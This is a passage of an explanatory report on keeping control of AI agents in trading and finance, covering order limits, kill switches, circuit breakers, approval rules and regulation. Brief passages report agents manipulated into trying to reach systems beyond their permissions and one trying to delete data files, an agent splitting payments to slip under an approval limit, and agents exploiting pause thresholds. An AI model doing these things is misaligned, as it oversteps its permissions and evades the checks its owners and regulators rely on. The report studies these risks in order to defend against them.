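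More than a year after the announcement, AI was still not being used in procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected its use to start that autumn. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives autumn of the following year as the target. In November Diella acted as a spokesperson rather than a system that awards contracts, presenting a plan for centralised purchasing in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports.

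Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). They placed its director and her deputy under house arrest and have examined 19 of its procurement procedures, worth up to about €59 million. They allege that people inside and outside the agency fixed the winners in advance, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). A court has yet to test these accusations, which concern the agency's own purchasing.

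There is no evidence yet on whether Diella reduces corruption in government contracts. If it starts to rank bids, the government could publish the bids, the criteria, the ranking and the name of the official who made the final choice. A losing company could then check whether the best bid won and, if it didn't, know whom to ask.

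## What keeping control would require

Explanations and audit trails mostly help people after an AI agent has acted. To prevent damage or stop it early, people need controls that take effect sooner. Stock markets already have several, which regulators wrote with simpler programs in mind, and the first guidance on AI agents draws on them. The main ones follow, roughly in the order in which they act.

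| Control | What triggers it | Who operates it | How fast it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and position limits | An order above a set price, size or total | The trading firm's or broker's software | Millionths of a second | Blocks some sensible orders |
| Kill switch | A loss limit, or a person's decision | The firm, its broker or the exchange | At once if automatic, minutes if a person decides | Leaves customers' orders unfilled |
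| Price band for one share | A price stuck at the edge of its band | The exchange that lists the share | 15 seconds | Stops trading in that share for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | All US share exchanges together | Seconds | Stops everyone for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |
| Approval of an agent's action | A payment or trade above a set amount | The agent's owner or a member of staff | Minutes or hours | Delays good deals along with bad ones |

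### Testing and limits before a trade

Detailed European Union rules on testing, known as RTS 6, have applied to algorithmic trading since 2018. A firm must test a program away from the live market, then release it with limits on what and how much it may trade. It must test again before any major change. Every year it must also check that its systems can handle twice their peak number of messages from the past six months.

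Test results sometimes lead a firm to keep its old program. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model didn't consistently beat the simpler program it was meant to replace, and its training data didn't resemble the data it would receive in live trading. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old program.

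No test covers every situation, so firms also need limits on live orders. In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires these limits. Until then, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name with no checks. Brokers must now reject orders that would take a customer past a credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

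Limits are useful because they work even when nobody understands the fault. Take the learning agent that mistakes the effect of its own selling for a signal to sell more. Suppose its broker allows five orders a minute, each for at most 200 shares and at no less than 3% below a reference price of £10. The most the agent can lose is

orders per minute × shares per order × largest allowed price gap × minutes until someone stops it

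which comes to 5 × 200 × £0.30, or £300 a minute. If a person needs four minutes to notice the problem and act, the agent loses at most £1,200.

This calculation assumes that the reference price stays fixed. If the broker instead measures the 3% from the last trade, each sale can be 3% below the one before. The fifth order then sells at £8.59, and the agent can lose £865 in the first minute instead of £300. Using a reference price from a few minutes earlier would prevent this, but it would also block sensible orders when real news moves the price quickly.

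Limits also fail when people can override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The order had triggered 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss them all without reading past the first few, and no limit rejected the order as a whole. UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million.

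Checking orders slows them slightly, but most investors will never notice the delay. In speed races like those in London, however, a firm that checks its orders carefully could lose to one that doesn't, so the checks need to apply to every firm.

### Kill switches

If a faulty program gets past the limits, the firm can still switch it off. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange, and to have software that alerts staff within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges can cancel a firm's orders too, and many do so automatically if the firm's connection fails.

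The weak point of a kill switch is usually the decision to use it. During Knight Capital's 45-minute malfunction, staff tried to repair the system instead of disconnecting it. A firm can avoid this by having the switch trigger automatically once losses reach a set amount, though it will then sometimes stop a program that was working correctly.

A kill switch also leaves the firm holding whatever its program had already bought. Suppose a market maker's program is about to sell 50,000 shares worth £10 each when the switch cancels the sale. If the price falls by 4% before a trader can take over, the firm loses £20,000. The firm therefore needs someone who can manage the position by hand.

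### Pauses in trading

In the flash crash of 2010, some Accenture shares sold for one cent. US exchanges then introduced price bands for individual stocks, which would have prevented those trades. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes.

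The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With so many pauses, traders couldn't do this reliably, and some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares at once when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its close on the previous day. If the index closed at 6,000, the three thresholds for the next day would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

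1. At 2:40 p.m. the index falls to 5,580. Every US share exchange stops trading for 15 minutes.
2. Trading resumes at 2:55. The index recovers a little and drops below 5,580 again, but nothing happens, because the 7% threshold works only once a day.
3. At 3:20 the index reaches 5,220, and trading stops until 3:35. If this had happened at 3:25 or later, trading would have continued.
4. At 3:50 the index reaches 4,800, and the exchanges close for the day.

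In the flash crash, the main indices fell about 9% from the previous day's close. No market-wide pause followed, because the lowest threshold for one was then 10%. Today's 7% threshold would have stopped trading for 15 minutes, longer than much of the crash itself, and people who needed to sell for ordinary reasons would have had to wait.

### Whether pauses calm a market

Supporters think a trading pause gives buyers time to arrive. Critics worry about a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near the threshold for a pause. If the index is down 6.5%, an investor who fears being unable to sell once trading stops at 7% has a reason to sell now, and her sale brings the pause closer. AI trading agents could easily learn to do the same, since the exact threshold is available to them.

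The best-known example is from China, which in January 2016 began pausing trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell by 5% and closing the market for the day when it fell by 7%. On 7 January the fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming after the first pause, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators dropped the system after four trading days. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had to hurry, but investors also had real reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency.

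A 2003 study examined five-minute price data from Taiwan's stock exchange, where a share's price could move by at most 7% a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster as they approached the lower one. The limits applied to single shares, so the findings may not be much of a guide to the effects of a market-wide pause.

US exchanges paused all trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% on three of those days and 5.2% on the other, and never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second pause. A working group of exchanges and market firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed trading. It found little sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a pause and so push prices towards the threshold.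 The group's members run the system, and we can't tell from four days what would have happened without it. But the wide gap between 7% and 13% probably helped, because sellers had less reason to rush when trading resumed.

Trading pauses seem most useful when prices fall because buyers have briefly disappeared, as in the futures market in 2010, where a five-second pause was enough. They can do much less when prices fall because of bad news that is true.

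### What an agent may do without asking

Many of the controls for trading programs would also work for AI agents, but besides sending orders, agents can open files, change suppliers' details and start other agents. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the Financial Stability Board warns that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps before staff can intervene.

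Having a person approve every action an AI agent takes is unworkable. If a company's finance agent completes 40 tasks a day, each with 300 steps, approving all 12,000 steps at ten seconds each would take 33 hours of staff time a day. The approvals might still miss a fraud, because looking up a supplier's bank details, updating them and paying an invoice can each look normal in isolation.

The draft therefore suggests that people approve only certain actions. Transactions above a set value would need approval from one or two people. A firm could also keep agents out of its payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment. The firm would also keep an audit trail of the agent's transactions.

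A value limit is easy to get round, by accident or on purpose, because an agent that needs approval to pay more than £1,000 can pay £900 ten times. A daily limit on the total paid to each recipient would stop this. In its final version, published on 15 October 2026, the Board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Such triggers improve on a value limit alone, since a first payment of £500 to an unknown account may be riskier than a monthly payment of £5,000 to the landlord.

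People who approve hundreds of requests may also stop reading them. A firm can check for this by slipping in some requests that it knows are wrong. If a reviewer approves eight out of 20 of these, the reviewer misses 40% of such errors. This is a better test than looking for staff who always say yes, as the draft recommends, because a high approval rate could simply mean that the agent is good.

Firms can also limit what an agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent and any agents it starts get only the access they need for their tasks. An agent that pays invoices needs to see them and pay approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to add new suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that in a large life insurer's tests, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried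 to delete data files. Narrow permissions reduce some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, because an agent that can't open an unexpected file has to stop and ask.

The draft suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version drops this idea and points out that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This seems wise, because a new employee told to cut costs knows not to cancel the fire insurance, while an agent may need an explicit rule. Employees also rarely gain new abilities overnight. An agent can change when somebody gives it new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), so an approval based on tests in January may be out of date by March.

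Switching an agent off can be harder than switching off a trading program. Stephen T, who responded to the draft as an individual, quotes its warning that overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible", and asks firms to test deactivation for important agents. A sensible test would check whether any other agents the agent started have also stopped, and whether payments it scheduled will still go out. The draft also describes a kill switch that gradually returns the work to people, which only works if the firm still has people who can do it.

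The Board's 12 recommended practices, which firms may adapt to their size and risks, are a useful checklist for a bank that wants to control its agents. But all of them are voluntary, so they give little protection if a bank doesn't want to control its agents.

### Whose agent it is, and who pays for its mistakes

A bank that receives an order from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed. The Board suggests that firms give each of their agents an identifier. For customers' agents, the bank also needs proof of consent, which banks told Barr was missing.

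A customer could sign a digital mandate that lets a particular agent spend, for example, up to £100 at a time and £300 a week on groceries until the end of the year. The shop and the bank can check the signature and refuse anything outside the mandate, and the customer can withdraw the mandate. Google announced a similar payment standard in September 2025. Breeden warned that competing standards could shut out some agents and shops, and a customer might then have to use whichever agent her bank or favourite shop supports.

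A mandate doesn't settle every dispute. Suppose a customer tells an agent to refill her fridge, and it buys £90 of yoghurt. UK banks normally have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, but this payment is within her mandate, so she probably authorised it. She could try to blame the agent's developer or the shop. Breeden listed liability for such errors among the biggest open issues for regulators.

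Courts are unlikely to accept that an AI agent is responsible for its own actions. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The case offers less guidance when the customer's own agent makes the mistake.

Firms can also learn from one another's accidents. The Board wants them to share details of incidents and near-misses, for instance through the industry groups that already exchange warnings about cyber attacks. If a fault affects each bank once in ten years, it will affect one bank in a group of 50 about every ten weeks, so the others could learn of it long before it reached them. But firms may keep quiet if they expect a fine or bad publicity. EU law has required financial firms to report major computer failures to regulators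 since January 2025, but a near-miss causes no failure and may go unreported.

### A halt for faulty AI models

Each of these controls applies to a single firm, a single agent or share prices. In her June speech, Breeden asked whether regulators also need guardrails that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question that the Bank of England and its partners could explore in simulations such as Project Logos.

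Halting only the agents that run on one model could have an advantage over a circuit breaker, which stops everyone, and only after prices have fallen a long way. If a regulator could see that those agents were behaving strangely, it might stop them and let other people go on buying.

Keeping control would first require knowing which model is behind each order. European identifiers show which algorithm made a decision, but not which supplier's language model it relied on. Even with that information, the reason for a sudden wave of selling would be unclear, because the agents may have believed a false headline or been the first to read a true one.

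False alarms would be a serious problem because real faults should be rare. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of dangerous faults and goes off by mistake on 1% of trading days. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, the alarm will go off by mistake about 25 times for each real fault. It would make more sense for the alarm to slow the suspect agents down, or require their owners to confirm large orders, and to halt trading fully only when prices are also collapsing.

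It is also unclear who should order the halt. The SEC can suspend trading in one company's shares for up to ten business days, and can close a whole exchange for up to 90 days if the president doesn't object. In the UK, the FCA, not Breeden's Bank of England, supervises exchanges and can tell them to suspend a share. But officials who first have to meet and agree would be too slow for a crash that lasts minutes, so they would have to set the conditions in advance and let software apply them.

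The model's supplier could act faster by switching the model off, but it can't see its customers' positions. A shutdown would also stop agents that were about to buy and cut off customers that don't trade, such as a hospital that uses the same model to book appointments.

The agents' open positions create a harder problem. Suppose an agent has bought £5,000 of shares for its owner, using £4,000 of borrowed money, and a halt stops it from selling. If the shares fall by 10% before the owner can take over, she loses half of the £1,000 she put in. The regulator could let halted agents make trades that reduce their risk, but in a crash those trades would mostly be sales, which the halt is supposed to prevent. The regulator therefore has to choose between protecting the owners and protecting the market. Halting trading for everyone avoids singling out these owners, but firms may still have to meet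 demands for cash while they can't sell anything to raise it.

Trading can also move elsewhere. Large companies' shares often trade in several countries, so sellers who can't trade in London may turn to New York, or to contracts that let them bet on the shares' prices. Some cryptocurrency exchanges are programs on a blockchain with no operator who can pause them. Regulators can block such an exchange's website, but AI agents can trade without it. Regulators would have to pressure the agents' owners or the companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and neither would work within minutes.

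Breeden also asked whether developers could build public goals into trading agents. A developer might estimate the harm an agent's trades do to others and subtract it from the agent's reward, so that Hall's imaginary trader Flo would no longer be rewarded for setting off forced sales. This penalty would act before a crisis, whereas a trading halt would come too late to prevent one. But a firm that used the penalty would earn less than rivals that left it out, so regulators would have to require it and then check how firms train their agents.

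### What the law already requires

The UK has mostly relied on existing rules. It kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and firms must certify that the staff who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job. In January 2026 members of parliament criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach", and in April the regulators agreed to take steps, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In June Breeden acknowledged that the rules weren't written for autonomous agents. CNA described this as a potential shift towards AI-specific rules. But in October the head of the FCA still wanted to make full use of existing laws first.

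The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, does more for borrowers than for markets. It lists systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk, so people must be able to oversee and stop them. An applicant like the baker can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

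The Act doesn't list trading as high-risk, so a trading agent falls mainly under RTS 6. RTS 6 applies to any program, whether an LLM agent or older software, that an investment firm uses to decide details of an order with little or no human involvement. It doesn't cover a private investor who connects an agent to her own account, although her broker still has to control the orders that pass through its systems.

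The United States has no comparable AI law. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules for firms whose software steers investors towards choices that benefit the firm, but it withdrew them in June 2025. House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions in June 2026, but as members of the minority they can't force the agency to answer them or to write new rules. The market access rule covers any order that goes through a broker, including orders from AI agents. But it only requires brokers to block orders that look like mistakes or exceed the customer's means, so an agent can still lose all of its owner's money through a long series of normal-sized trades.
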